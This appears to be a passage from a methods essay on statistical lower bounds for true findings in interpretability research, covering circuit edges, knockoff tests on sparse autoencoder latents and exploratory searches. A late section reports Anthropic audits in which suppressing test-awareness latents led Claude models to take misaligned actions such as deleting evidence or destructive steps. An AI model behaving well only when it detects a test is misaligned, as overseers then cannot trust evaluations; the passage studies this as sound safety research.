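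She doesn't have to patch all 32,491 edges. She can use EAP-IG on one set of prompts to choose 500 edges, then patch only those on 1,000 new prompts, which takes about half a million runs. Her candidates are then the 500 edges. If she has no new prompts, she can patch the 500 on the original prompts, keep all 32,491 edges as candidates, and give every edge she didn't patch a p-value of 1. Raising a p-value can never make a Simes or Bonferroni test reject, so the bounds remain valid even though the same prompts produced the shortlist.

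Suppose her circuit has 200 edges, of which 150 have p-values of 0.00001 from real patching, and every other candidate has a p-value above 0.05. The lower bounds on the number of true findings in the circuit would be as follows.

| Candidates | Simes tests | Hommel's correction | Holm's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 edges, new prompts | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| All 32,491 edges, same prompts | 144 | 79 | 0 |

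When all the edges are candidates, closed testing still guarantees at least 79 true findings under any dependence between edges, but Holm's method can't confirm any individual edge.

Real patching removes the approximation error, but it doesn't lead to a unique circuit. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) adapted ACDC's approach to image models and found circuits about ten times smaller than EAP-IG's at similar accuracy. Circuits found from different samples of the same image class had overlaps of only 0.6 to 0.8.

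### Edges that matter and circuits that work

If d(S) is 144, the researcher can say that at least 144 of the 200 edges matter, in the sense that patching any one of them in the otherwise intact model changes the output by more than her minimum. She can't conclude that the 200 edges together carry out the task. To test that, she has to patch every edge outside the circuit at once and measure how much of the model's performance remains. Mueller and colleagues define a circuit's faithfulness as

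f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty)),

where m is a measure such as the logit difference and "empty" means that all edges are patched. If m is 3.5 for the full model, 0.5 for the empty circuit and 2.0 for the researcher's circuit, f is 0.5.

The number of important edges in a circuit does not determine its faithfulness, because of the same chains and backups that complicate the counting of heads. If a task depends on a chain of four edges and the circuit contains only three of them, all three are true findings, but the circuit can't do the task, so its faithfulness is 0. If the model has two parallel paths, either of which is enough for the task, and the circuit contains only one of them, its faithfulness is 1 but none of its edges is a true finding.

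The second case resembles what happens in real models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models on a token-sequence copying task. They argue that many edges are individually dispensable because the computation can take other routes, so quite different circuits can do the same job.

They also found that a common way of testing circuits is misleading. Many researchers preserve every outgoing edge of any component that is the source of an edge in the circuit, including edges that the algorithm rejected. This raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with preserving only the selected edges. Testing a claim about a set of edges therefore requires preserving only those edges.

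### Tests of whole circuits

In an early attempt to apply hypothesis testing to whole circuits, Shi and colleagues (2024) proposed three tests. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the full model. Under the null hypothesis, this happens on roughly half of all prompts, between 40% and 60% with the tolerance they chose. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's scores still depend statistically on the full model's. They shouldn't if the circuit is responsible for all of the model's performance on the task. A circuit fails the minimality test, described earlier, if at least one of its edges is unnecessary.

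They applied these tests to six published circuits. Two came from Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into a transformer, so the right circuit was known in advance. Researchers had discovered the other four in trained models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (repeating an earlier sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
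| Docstring (naming the next argument in Python code) | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The docstring result is unclear because the paper contradicts itself. The main text reports that the circuit is minimal, but the appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges stand out from irrelevant ones.

None of the four discovered circuits was close to equivalent to the full model. The indirect object circuit scored higher than the full model on 24% of prompts, and the other three did so on 10% or less.

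In all three tests the null hypothesis is that the circuit is good, so a circuit passes unless the data show a defect. Small experiments therefore make passing easier. For example, a circuit that scored higher than the model on 2 of 10 prompts would have an equivalence p-value of 0.18 and pass. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference.

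Shi and colleagues' sufficiency test is closer to what a true-finding bound needs, because its null hypothesis is that the circuit is no more faithful than most random circuits. The test compares the circuit with 100 random ones. If the circuit is more faithful than at least 96 of them, the researcher can claim with 95% confidence that it is more faithful than 90% of all such random circuits. The indirect object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful even than random circuits with 90% as many edges as the whole model. They conclude that the discovered circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random, which seems fair.

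*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes a stricter approach to whole circuits. It uses mathematical verification to prove that, on a given set of inputs, a circuit stays faithful whatever values from a continuous range replace the activations outside it. So far the approach is limited to small image models.

### Reversing the minimality test

Shi and colleagues' minimality test compares the effect of removing a circuit edge with the effect of removing a randomly added edge. Its null hypothesis is that the circuit edge has a larger effect than more than 90% of the added edges. A lower bound on the number of true findings needs the opposite null hypothesis, that the circuit edge has a larger effect than at most 90% of them.

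If the edge's effect is larger than those of all n added edges in a random sample, the p-value is 0.9ⁿ. For a circuit of 200 edges, 79 added edges are enough to bring the p-value below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00025.

But 90% is too low a standard for this purpose. By definition, about a tenth of irrelevant edges have larger effects than the other nine tenths, so a circuit made of 200 random edges would contain about 20 "true findings". With a standard of 99% it would contain about two. The binomial calculation also allows for chance in the choice of added edges but not in the choice of prompts. Both problems have a fairly simple solution:

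1. Find the circuit on one set of prompts and fix it.
2. On the same prompts, add random paths and measure the effects of removing the added edges. Set δ to the 99th percentile of these effects.
3. On new prompts, remove each circuit edge in turn and test the null hypothesis that its mean effect is at most δ.
4. Compute d(S) for any set S of the circuit's edges.

The researcher has to fix the circuit first because an edge's effect depends on which other edges are present. In the example with two parallel paths, removing an edge from the full model does nothing, while removing it from the circuit destroys the circuit's performance. If she revised the circuit after seeing the test results, she would change the null hypotheses.

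Random paths will sometimes include an edge that matters. In the original test, this makes the standard too high and can lead researchers to discard useful edges. In the reversed version, it only raises δ and lowers the bound, which is a safer error. But if the added edges have almost no effect, as with the docstring circuit, δ is close to zero and trivial edges count as true findings, so she should also set a floor for δ, such as 1% of the model's score.

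### Stable edges

Two methods from 2026 address the instability of circuits by keeping only edges that appear consistently. Certified Circuits, by Anani and colleagues, reruns a discovery algorithm 1,000 times, each time deleting each prompt with a fixed probability p. It certifies an edge as part of the circuit if a statistical test, Bonferroni-corrected over all edges, indicates that the edge appears in more than a share τ of all such runs.

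Suppose someone changes r of the prompts. A run's result can change only if at least one changed prompt survives deletion, which happens with probability at most 1 − pʳ. The share of runs that include the edge can therefore fall by at most that amount, and it stays above one half as long as 1 − pʳ ≤ τ − 0.5. For indirect objects, Anani and colleagues used p = 0.95 and τ = 0.9, which gives r = 9. Someone could add, remove or replace any nine of the 100 prompts, and each certified edge would still appear in most runs.

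The certified circuits were also smaller. For indirect objects, the best EAP-IG circuit used 30% of GPT-2 Small's edges and the certified one used 13%, and both had perfect accuracy on test prompts. For the greater-than task, the figures were 4% and 1%.

Some certificates cover as many as 59 changes, but only with a deletion probability of 0.99. With 100 prompts, each run then includes one prompt on average, and 37% of random subsets would be empty. Part of this stability may come from how little data each run uses.

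*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) varies the analyst's choices instead of the data. It starts with one graph of estimated effects between features for a single prompt, prunes it with several combinations of thresholds, and keeps the edges that survive every time. This consensus circuit was about 40 times smaller than the union of all the pruned versions. With nine combinations, the consensus circuit kept 81% of the total estimated influence in Gemma-2-2B and 89% in Llama-3.2-1B. On 13 of the 50 Gemma prompts, the same number of edges chosen at random from the union did at least as well.

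The idea for CIRCUS comes from stability selection, a statistical method that can limit false discoveries under certain assumptions. Parekh points out that a fixed list of thresholds does not meet those assumptions, so CIRCUS has no such guarantee. He tested the circuits by actually patching nodes on 20 prompts. Patching all the consensus circuit's nodes together moved the output towards another prompt's answer by 19.4 on average, compared with 1.6 for other nodes of similar estimated influence. This is good evidence for the nodes as a group, but the evidence for single edges is weaker, because the correlation between an edge's stability and its ablation effect was only 0.29.

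Stable edges can still be spurious. Certified Circuits can certify an edge that EAP-IG overestimates on every prompt, and CIRCUS applies all its thresholds to the same estimated effects, so an overestimated edge can pass them all. Edges can also be real but unstable, for instance if two similar edges lie near the cut-off and each is included only some of the time. The familywise correction that Anani and colleagues apply limits the probability of wrongly declaring any edge stable, but it doesn't address whether the stable edges affect the output.

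Stability is still useful for choosing what to test. A researcher could take the certified edges as her 500 candidates, patch them on new prompts, and compute a bound for any subset she chooses.

### Whole circuits as candidates

In closed testing, a candidate can be a complete circuit as well as a single edge. The null hypothesis for a circuit could be that its faithfulness is at most 0.8, so a true finding would be a circuit that recovers more than 80% of the model's performance. Researchers usually want to make this kind of claim.

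The test should avoid calculating faithfulness separately for each prompt. Wu and colleagues found that the extreme values this produces tend to occur when the model's own behaviour, the denominator, is small. The researcher can instead compute

Z = m(circuit) − 0.8 × m(model) − 0.2 × m(empty)

for each prompt and test whether its mean is above zero. This is equivalent to asking whether faithfulness based on averages exceeds 0.8, provided the full model does better than the empty circuit. A circuit can also score far above 1 by leaving out components that hurt performance. If she wants it to imitate the model, and not only to do well, she should also test whether faithfulness is below an upper limit such as 1.2, and use the larger of the two p-values.

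Candidate circuits overlap heavily, which affects the meaning of the count more than the statistics. A researcher could make 32,291 new circuits from one good circuit of 200 edges by adding a different useless edge each time. Nearly all would meet the standard, so a bound of 30,000 true findings would describe a single discovery. Even for a more sensible list, such as the 7,561 circuits that Mahale obtained from different settings, a high count might only mean that many settings produce variations on the same circuit. A bound of at least 1 is easier to interpret, because it means that at least one of the chosen circuits works.

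Each circuit cut from one ranking contains the smaller ones, apart from minor differences in pruning. A researcher can use closed testing to find out how small a circuit can be and still work, without assuming anything about dependence between the tests. She makes the ranking on one set of prompts and tests the circuits on another. Her local test for a group of circuits uses only the p-value of the largest circuit in the group. Closed testing then amounts to testing the circuits from largest to smallest, each at 5%, and stopping at the first result that isn't significant.

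For example, the circuits with 50%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 2% of the edges might have p-values of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.004, 0.03 and 0.21. She stops at 2% and can report with 95% confidence that the 5% circuit, with about 1,600 edges, meets the standard. With a Bonferroni correction for the benchmark's nine sizes below 100%, the smallest circuit she could report would be the 10% one. Shi and colleagues found that the faithfulness of the indirect object circuit does not change steadily as edges are removed, so a smaller circuit might meet the standard even though a larger one failed. She would miss that smaller circuit, but the guarantee would still hold.

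Her result applies only to the kind of prompts she tested. Wu and colleagues studied subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small and found two groups of sentence templates whose circuits shared almost no edges. A circuit that passes on one group may fail on the other, so she might want to run a separate sequence of tests for each template and divide the 5% error rate among them.

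## Sparse autoencoder features for sentiment: from an average error rate to a bound

Researchers can ablate heads and edges one at a time, but they usually find sparse autoencoder latents by looking for ones whose activity correlates with a label. Latents also correlate with one another, so many correlate with the label only because they tend to be active alongside a latent that carries the information. Enkhbayar addresses this by comparing each latent with a synthetic counterpart. His method controls only the false discovery rate, but his published numbers are detailed enough to compute a lower bound on the number of true findings.

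### Latents and their copies

Enkhbayar studied Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, using an existing sparse autoencoder that splits the activations at one layer into 32,768 latents. He ran 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labeled positive or negative, through the model and kept the 512 latents with the highest average activity as candidates. This step didn't use the labels, so it doesn't bias the later tests.

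The null hypothesis for each latent is that it has no information about the label beyond what the other 511 provide. Ordinary correlation can't test this. If reviewers often write "brilliant performance", a latent for "performance" will correlate with praise even if it adds no information beyond the latent for "brilliant".

To separate the two, Enkhbayar used model-X knockoffs, a method from *Panning for Gold* (2016). It works as follows:

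1. Create a synthetic copy of each latent, called a knockoff, from the latents' activations alone, without looking at the labels. Swapping any of the latents with their copies must leave the joint distribution of all 1,024 variables unchanged, so each copy has the same correlations with the other latents as its original does.
2. Train one classifier to predict the label from the 512 latents and the 512 copies together. Enkhbayar used logistic regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero.
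3. For each latent, compute W = |coefficient of the latent| − |coefficient of its copy|.
4. Find the smallest threshold t for which (1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) is at most 0.1, and select the latents with W ≥ t.

The copy of the "performance" latent is as strongly correlated with "brilliant" as the "performance" latent itself. If neither adds information, the classifier is equally likely to give the larger coefficient to either one. W is then equally likely to be positive or negative, and its sign is independent of its size and of the signs for other null latents (latents whose null hypotheses are true). The number of latents with W at or below −t therefore estimates the number of null latents with W at or above t.

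The threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed it. Because the ratio had to be at most 0.1, at most 11 statistics were at or below −0.158. Unless there were ties, there were exactly 11, because the next statistic down the list must have been a twelfth negative one, which would have raised the ratio above 0.1.

The copies reproduce the correlations between latents, so the method doesn't need the Simes test's assumption about dependence. But the researcher has to know the joint distribution of the latents well enough to make such copies.

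### What an average of 10% allows

Enkhbayar suggests that researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". A false discovery rate of 10% doesn't justify that claim, because it limits only the average share of false positives, and the share in any one study can be higher.

The coin tosses show how often that would happen. Suppose a researcher sorts the statistics by size, ignoring their signs, and goes down the list, stopping just before the twelfth negative one. She has passed 11 negative statistics and, say, 129 positive ones, which are her findings. If all the negative ones come from null latents, the number of findings that are null latents behaves like the number of heads before the twelfth tail. The average is 12, or 9.3% of 129, which is within the 10% limit. But in 42% of such studies, 13 or more findings would be false, which is over 10%. In 4%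 of them, 22 or more would be false, which is at least 17%.

Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of the latents are noise or spurious correlations, but failing to pass the threshold doesn't show this. Of the 512 statistics, 332 were positive, at least 152 more than were negative. Null latents should be positive and negative about equally often, so the excess suggests that roughly 150 or more latents carry information, including some below the threshold. He describes the latents with the most negative statistics as misleading, but about half of all null latents should have negative statistics by chance.

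As further evidence, he reports that the average statistic of the selected latents was 5.4 times the average size of the others' statistics, and he considers a ratio of 2 to 3 meaningful. Some separation was inevitable because he selected the latents for their large statistics. Selecting the top quarter of normally distributed noise would give a ratio of about 2.

### A bound from the same statistics

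Katsevich and Ramdas (2018), in *Simultaneous high-probability bounds on the false discovery proportion*, prove that knockoff statistics also support a bound that holds at every point on the sorted list at once. If b of the statistics so far are negative, the number of false findings among the positive ones is, with confidence 1 − α, at most

c × (1 + b), rounded down, where c = log(1/α) / log(2 − α).

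At α = 0.05, c is 2.996/0.668, or about 4.49.

This multiplier comes from a gambling argument. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets on the signs of the null latents in order. A positive sign multiplies her money by 1.95 and a negative sign multiplies it by 0.05. These average to 1, so the game is fair. If the number of positive signs ever reaches 4.49 × (1 + the number of negative signs), she has at least $20, because 1.95 to the power of 4.49 is 20. In a fair game, the probability of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20. The formula counts the negative signs of all latents, not just the null ones, which can only raise the limit.

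For the 129 selected latents, b is 11, so the limit is 4.49 × 12 = 53.8. At most 53 of them are false, and at least 76 (59%) are true findings. This calculation is only an illustration, because Enkhbayar did not compute a bound, and it holds only if his copies are valid. The lower bound of 59% is well short of the 90% that his wording implies.

The limit holds at every point in the list, so the researcher can also apply it to just the ten highest-ranked latents. Their statistics were all above 0.8 and the most negative statistic was −0.445, so no negative statistic comes before them. At most 4 of the ten are therefore false, which leaves at least 6 true findings.

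The limit is never below 4, which is a problem for small studies. Katsevich and Ramdas applied their bound to the UK Biobank, a genetic dataset of half a million people. An earlier knockoff analysis with a false discovery rate of 10% had linked 1,460 regions of the genome to platelet count. The bound gave 95% confidence that at most 10% of the top 813 were false. For diabetes, the earlier analysis had found 50 regions, but no set of them met the 10% standard. To meet it, a study needs at least 40 positive statistics before the first negative one, or 80 before the second.

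### Fewer stopping points and smaller sets

The multiplier is so high partly because it covers every point at which the researcher might stop. Li, Maathuis and Goeman (2024) get lower limits in *Simultaneous false discovery proportion bounds via knockoffs and closed testing* by working directly with the probabilities of the coin tosses.

In the simplest case, taken from earlier work by Janson and Su, the researcher commits to a single stopping point. If she decides in advance to stop at the twelfth negative statistic, she can be 96% confident of at most 21 false findings, because the probability of 22 or more heads before the twelfth tail is 4.0%. She can instead commit to two points, the first and the twelfth negative statistics. The probability of six or more heads before the first tail is 1.6%, and that of 23 or more before the twelfth is 2.9%. These add up to less than 5%, so she can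 be more than 95% confident that there are at most 5 false findings at the first point and at most 22 at the second. The next table shows what each plan would have guaranteed for Enkhbayar's latents.

| Stopping points fixed in advance | True findings in the top 10 | True findings in all 129 |
|---|---|---|
| Every point (Katsevich and Ramdas) | 6 | 76 |
| First and twelfth negative statistics | 5 | 107 |
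| Twelfth negative statistic only | 0 | 108 |

She can't choose the twelfth point after seeing that the list of 129 ends there. Li and colleagues recommend a fixed series of points, spaced increasingly far apart down the list, and use simulated coin tosses to find low limits that hold at all of them together. For height in the UK Biobank, this raised the number of regions that could be reported with a guarantee that at most 20% were false findings from 2,175 to 4,157.

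They also prove that these bounds are a form of closed testing. To reproduce the limit of 21, for example, the local test for a group takes the 33 members with the largest absolute statistics and rejects the group if at least 22 of them are positive. Adapting this test to the size of each group never lowers the bounds, in line with the theorem by Goeman and colleagues on improving such methods. In most of the simulations, however, it changed the bounds little or not at all.

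Like any closed testing method, this one gives a bound for every subset. If the researcher picks 60 of the 129 latents for any reason, Katsevich and Ramdas's limit of 53 false findings guarantees at least 7 true ones. If she reports six latents that seem to concern disappointment, the bound is 2 when all six have statistics above 0.445. The bound is 0 when all six statistics are between 0.158 and 0.297, because at least five negative statistics are larger in absolute value.

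The bound for a single latent is always 0. Even latent 8905, which had the highest statistic, contributes only one positive sign, which happens by chance half the time. It takes five positive signs in a row to bring the probability below 5%. Knockoffs are therefore better suited to claims about dozens of latents than to claims about a handful.

### Whether the signs are fair coins

All these guarantees assume that the sign of each null latent is a fair coin toss, which requires copies with the right joint distribution. Enkhbayar writes at one point that his approach does not assume normality, but he generated his copies as if the latents followed a multivariate normal distribution.

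Sparse latents are far from Gaussian. Latent 26371, the third-ranked in his list, is active on only 5.2% of inputs. If it had the same strength whenever it was active, a Gaussian variable with the same mean and standard deviation would be negative on 41% of sentences and exactly zero on none. Swapping such a latent with its copy would change the joint distribution.

Matching only the means and correlations is sometimes enough. *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs* (2025) gives conditions under which approximate copies still control the false discovery rate as samples grow, although they lose the guarantee for finite samples. But in *Knockoffs for the mass* (2018), where the data came from a mixture of three Gaussians, copies from a single Gaussian fitted to all the data gave a false discovery rate of 56%, compared with 18% for valid copies. This is worrying for Enkhbayar's result,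 because a latent that switches between off and on also behaves like a mixture.

He also had to estimate the correlations. With 512 latents, that meant estimating about 131,000 variances and covariances from 4,096 sentences. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) shows that the false discovery rate stays under control if the variables really are Gaussian and the estimation error is small. This problem is easier to solve than the first, because a researcher can estimate the correlations from as many unlabelled reviews as she likes, but more reviews won't make the latents Gaussian. Li and colleagues leave simultaneous bounds for estimated distributions to future work, so nobody can yet say how far off the figure of 76 might be.

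A researcher could test her knockoff copies with artificial labels. *Knockoffs for the mass* generates such labels from a random subset of the variables, so the remaining variables are known to be null. She could generate labels from 50 of the 512 latents, chosen at random, rerun the whole procedure many times, and check whether the other 462 get positive and negative signs equally often.

Enkhbayar also drew the copies only once, which adds uncertainty. According to *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024), two runs of the same knockoff procedure on the same data can select "wildly different" sets. The bound is valid for one draw, but not if the researcher tries several and reports the one with the most findings. *Derandomizing Knockoffs* (2020) repeats the draw many times and keeps the variables that enough of the runs select.

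*Derandomized knockoffs* (2022) instead averages e-values over the runs, which controls the false discovery rate. In Enkhbayar's run, each selected latent would have an e-value of 512/12, or 42.7, and the others would have 0. Declaring 129 findings at 10% requires e-values of at least 39.7, so the same 129 would pass. But a latent selected in only half the runs would average about 21, and could pass only if at least 240 latents had averages that high. Averaging therefore makes the list more stable but usually shorter.

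### When two latents share a concept

Even with perfect copies, the number of true findings depends on how the sparse autoencoder divides up concepts. If one latent responds to praise and no other latent provides the same information, it counts as one true finding. If the autoencoder had instead learned two identical latents for praise, neither would add information to the other, so both null hypotheses would be true and the count would fall to 0. If each of the two had a little noise of its own, each would add slightly to the other and the count would be 2.

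| Latents for praise | Correlated with the label | Informative beyond the others | Informative as a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two identical | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Two nearly identical | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The model computes the same thing in all three rows. Only the dictionary that researchers use to describe it has changed.

In practice, she would probably miss the two nearly identical latents, although both are true findings. Suppose the latents have a correlation of 0.99 with each other and each has a correlation of 0.5 with the label. With 4,096 sentences, a correlation of 0.5 is 32 standard errors from zero. Once she accounts for one latent, the other's remaining correlation with the label is only 0.04, or 2.6 standard errors, which is too weak to stand out among 512 candidates.

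Near-duplicates also force the copies to be similar to their originals, and W is informative only if a copy differs from its original. In Enkhbayar's construction, a single number s controls this difference for all the latents. If every latent has a variance of 1, the correlation between a latent and its copy is 1 − s. For the copies to be valid, s can't exceed 2 × (1 − r), where r is the correlation between the two most similar latents. One pair with a correlation of 0.99 therefore limits s to 0.02, so all 512 copies have a correlation of at least 0.98 with their originals.

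Adjusting the estimated correlations to get around this can break the exchangeability that knockoffs depend on. *Rejoinder* (2019), part of a debate about knockoffs in genetics, discusses a simulation in which other researchers had almost redundant variables and shrank the estimated covariances to get copies that differed from the originals. Enkhbayar added 0.002 to each variance to keep the calculation stable. He does not report how redundant his latents were, so it is hard to know whether the addition mattered.

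Geneticists group near-duplicates. Neighbouring genetic variants are strongly correlated, so the UK Biobank analysis tested whole regions, and Li and colleagues note that their bounds work for groups in the same way. A researcher could use unlabelled text to cluster latents with correlations above, say, 0.9, and then test whether each cluster adds information beyond the others. This would give a count of 1 in every row of the table. Clustering wouldn't help when an autoencoder splits praise into separate latents for "wonderful", "brilliant" and "moving", since latents that respond to different reviews may not be strongly correlated. A larger dictionary could then produce more true findings from the same model.

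The count also depends on which latents the researcher leaves out. Enkhbayar tested each latent against 511 others and ignored the remaining 32,256. If a rare latent for "masterpiece" is among those ignored, a common latent that often activates with it may count as a true finding only because the more informative latent was left out.

### Latents from another training run

A bound for 512 latents treats them as fixed, but training another sparse autoencoder on the same model gives a different set of candidates. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should measure this difference. They trained autoencoders with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M, starting from different random values, and matched the latents from each pair of runs so that their directions were as similar as possible. A similarity of 1 means that two latents point in exactly the same or exactly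 opposite directions.

The best type, TopK, which allows only a fixed number of latents to be active at a time, reached an average similarity of about 0.80. Earlier work on standard autoencoders had found overlaps as low as 30%. The 0.80 is somewhat inflated, because Song and colleagues tried various settings for each type of autoencoder and reported the most consistent one.

Rare latents were much less stable. Those active on fewer than about 2.4 of every million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most common ones. This supports Enkhbayar's decision to keep the most active latents, although that decision excludes the specialised latents that interpretability researchers often want to write about. More similar pairs of latents also had closer meanings. When a language model compared automatic descriptions of paired latents on a scale from 1 to 10, the most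 similar pairs averaged 8.3 and the least similar 1.7.

Song and colleagues also trained autoencoders on artificial data with 80 known features. With 160 latents, the learned directions had a similarity of 0.95 to the true features but only 0.77 to each other across runs. When there are more latents than features, several latents can match the same feature well, and different runs may learn different ones. Low similarity between runs therefore doesn't prove that the latents are spurious, but it does mean that a result such as "76 of 129" describes one autoencoder. A researcher who wants to generalise to others has to repeat the analysis on several.

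### From association to intervention

In Enkhbayar's study, a true finding is a latent that helps predict how a human labelled a sentence. He acknowledges that this doesn't imply causal importance. The text contains the sentiment, so a latent can predict the label even if the model never uses that latent, and latents in a network with random weights might also predict it.

Guo and colleagues prove that more data of the same kind can't close this gap. Suppose two directions in the activations always have the same value in ordinary text, and later layers read only the second. The output follows the first direction perfectly, so a linear probe (a regression of the output on that direction) predicts that raising it by 1 will raise the output by 1. The real effect is 0, because later layers don't read the first direction. More ordinary text can't reveal this, because the two values never differ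 there. The result covers any statistic based only on activations and outputs, including knockoff statistics.

To find out how much this matters in practice, they ablated single latents in GPT-2, two Gemma models and a Llama model, on tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. They compared the actual changes in the output with two predictions, one from a linear probe and the other from multiplying the change in the activations by the gradient of the output, the same approximation that edge attribution patching uses.

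| Model | Gradient predicts the right sign | Probe predicts the right sign |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% |

The probe does worse than guessing partly because of how it was scored. It reads only the last token of the prompt, where many latents are never active. For those latents it predicts no change, which Guo and colleagues count as a wrong sign. In a follow-up analysis, they used probes that averaged over all the tokens, which nearly eliminated the zero predictions. The sign these probes predicted still differed from the gradient's for 16% to 54% of latents, depending on the model and the type of probe. That range is a fairer measure of how poorly association predicts the effect of an intervention, though it compares the probe's prediction with the gradient's, not with the result of an actual ablation.

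The gradient prediction was badly wrong for most latents when Guo and colleagues added a latent's direction to the activations at five times its highest observed strength.

Controlling errors in the search doesn't solve the problem either. Guo and colleagues chose some of their latents by applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to a measure of association that allows for correlated latents. For these latents, the median effect predicted by the gradient was only 3% to 5% of the effect implied by the probe. So even with a lower bound of 76 true findings about association, very few latents may matter when a researcher intervenes.

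To count those, she could treat Enkhbayar's 129 latents as a shortlist and ablate each one on new reviews. She might measure how much the model prefers "good" to "bad" as the next word after a review. The null hypothesis for each latent would be that ablating it changes this preference by at most δ on average. With 1,000 reviews, this takes 130,000 runs of a very small model. Each latent then has its own p-value, so closed testing can confirm individual latents, which knockoff signs can't do. With only 129 candidates, even a Bonferroni correction would only require a p-value below about 0.0004. As with heads, she would have to ablate latents together to detect any that can substitute for each other.

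## Searches that continue while results come in

Closed testing lets a researcher choose any set of candidates, but she has to fix the list of candidates, the test for each one and the local test before she sees any results. In practice, researchers tend to change all three as they search. Suppose she ablates the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small, finds little, and switches her measure from accuracy to the logit difference. Several heads now stand out. She drops a template on which the model performs badly, plots the remaining results, and suspects that two heads respond mainly to women's names. She then tests this hypothesis on the same prompts. A bound that holds for every subset of the 144 heads doesn't account for any of this, because her final hypothesis was never on the list.

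### Choices that nobody counts

The statistician Ruth Heller (2011) raised this problem in a discussion printed alongside Goeman and Solari's method. Heller points out that a researcher who gets an idea from a graph can't say how many other ideas she dismissed while looking at it. Researchers may therefore unintentionally correct for only some of the hypotheses they examined. Heller adds that it is hard to choose a good local test without looking at the data, but that the test loses its guarantee if the researcher looks.

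The number of true findings that closed testing guarantees can depend heavily on the choice of local test. In their *Rejoinder* (2011), Goeman and Solari compare three tests on a well-known dataset of 7,129 genes. Closed testing guarantees 37 true findings with Bonferroni tests, 148 with Simes tests, and at least 1,828 with Fisher's method. A researcher who tried all three and kept the highest number would choose Fisher's method, which is too lenient for these data because it assumes that the genes are independent.

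Model audits by AI companies show how such choices arise in interpretability. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), published with the model, describes an investigation into whether the model behaves well partly because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's researchers trained a sparse autoencoder whose latent index numbers run above one million. They looked for latents that had become more active during the later stages of the model's training. On several sets of prompts designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, the ten latents with the largest increases included some that seemed to concern fake or fictional content. The model had also begun to say more often that it was being tested. Because of these two findings, the researchers focused the investigation mainly on awareness of testing.

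The researchers picked four latents from the rankings and left out others, including one for sexual roleplay that ranked first on the prompts about financial crime. They added six latents found by "ad-hoc methods", such as checking which ones were active when the model mentioned a test, and four more directions from contrasting pairs of prompts. They suppressed each of the 14 directions in turn and counted how often the model took a misaligned action, such as deleting evidence, on 100 prompts. They tuned the suppression strength by hand, aiming for the largest visible effect that did not make the model incoherent.

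The unmodified model took no misaligned actions on these prompts. The most effective direction produced eight or nine. If nine prompts change and all change in the same direction, a sign test gives a p-value of 1/2⁹, or 0.002. How convincing this is depends on what the researchers could have reported:

| List of candidates | Bonferroni threshold | Changed prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 directions, one strength | 0.0036 | 9 |
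| 14 directions, five strengths | 0.0007 | 11 |
| One million latents, one strength | 0.00000005 | 25 |

The five strengths are an assumption for illustration. The list of a million is probably too long, because the researchers chose the first four latents by their activity and not by the effect of suppressing them. But they looked at the effects when tuning the strength, so a list of 14 is too short.

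Anthropic's researchers also suppressed ten randomly chosen latents by the same amount, which produced no misaligned actions. This is good evidence that the results aren't what any disturbance to the model would produce. It is weak evidence about any one direction, because even a direction that beats all ten controls has a p-value of 1/11. To get below 0.0036, they would have needed 279 controls. They repeated the experiment on other prompts and reported that the effect depended heavily on the dataset, with a small increase on prompts about sabotaging research and none on prompts about financial crime.

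A later investigation, of Claude Mythos Preview (released in 2026), also mixed planned and unplanned choices. Anthropic's researchers began with a list of concepts to monitor, such as deception and distress, and added latents they noticed while reading transcripts. In another experiment, they steered the model with a "large panel" of candidate directions and reported three clusters that reliably affected destructive actions. To calculate a lower bound on how many of those clusters are true findings, a reader would need results for the whole panel, including directions that had no effect.

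Such searches can still be reasonable. Anthropic describes a tool that compares the latents of two models and warns that one comparison can turn up thousands of latents, of which only a small fraction may matter. The company treats the tool as a first screen and then validates a few of the results. A search like this needs a separate guarantee for its results.

### Setting some data aside

Heller proposes exploring in two stages. The researcher first sets aside a small part of the data, such as 100 subjects out of 500 or 15 out of 100, and explores it however she likes to decide on her hypotheses and tests. She then applies closed testing to the rest of the data, where she can still choose any set of findings after seeing the results.

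In a search over heads, a researcher might use 200 of 1,000 prompts to choose the ablation method, the output measure, the smallest effect worth reporting and the local test. She could then use the other 800 to compute a lower bound on the number of true findings in every set of heads. Unlike in ordinary data splitting, she doesn't have to choose the heads in the first stage.

Goeman and Solari call the proposal practical and "elegantly simple", but object that choosing the most powerful test or the best model may itself take a lot of data, so a small pilot may not be enough. They add that if the pilot uses poor methods, the same argument would justify a pilot for the pilot, and so on without end. They also note that in practice researchers check the fit of a model before deciding which test to use, follow up patterns in plots, and try another test when the first is disappointing. They conclude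 that no formal method can cover the freest kind of exploration, which they call "too fluid".

The first objection matters less for a network than for a medical study, because a researcher can often generate as many pilot prompts as she needs. The second objection doesn't undermine the guarantee, which depends only on the final stage. If she learns from the final stage that she measured the wrong thing, she can treat it as another pilot, but she then needs new data for a new final stage. She also can't keep the original bound if she makes even a small change after the final stage.

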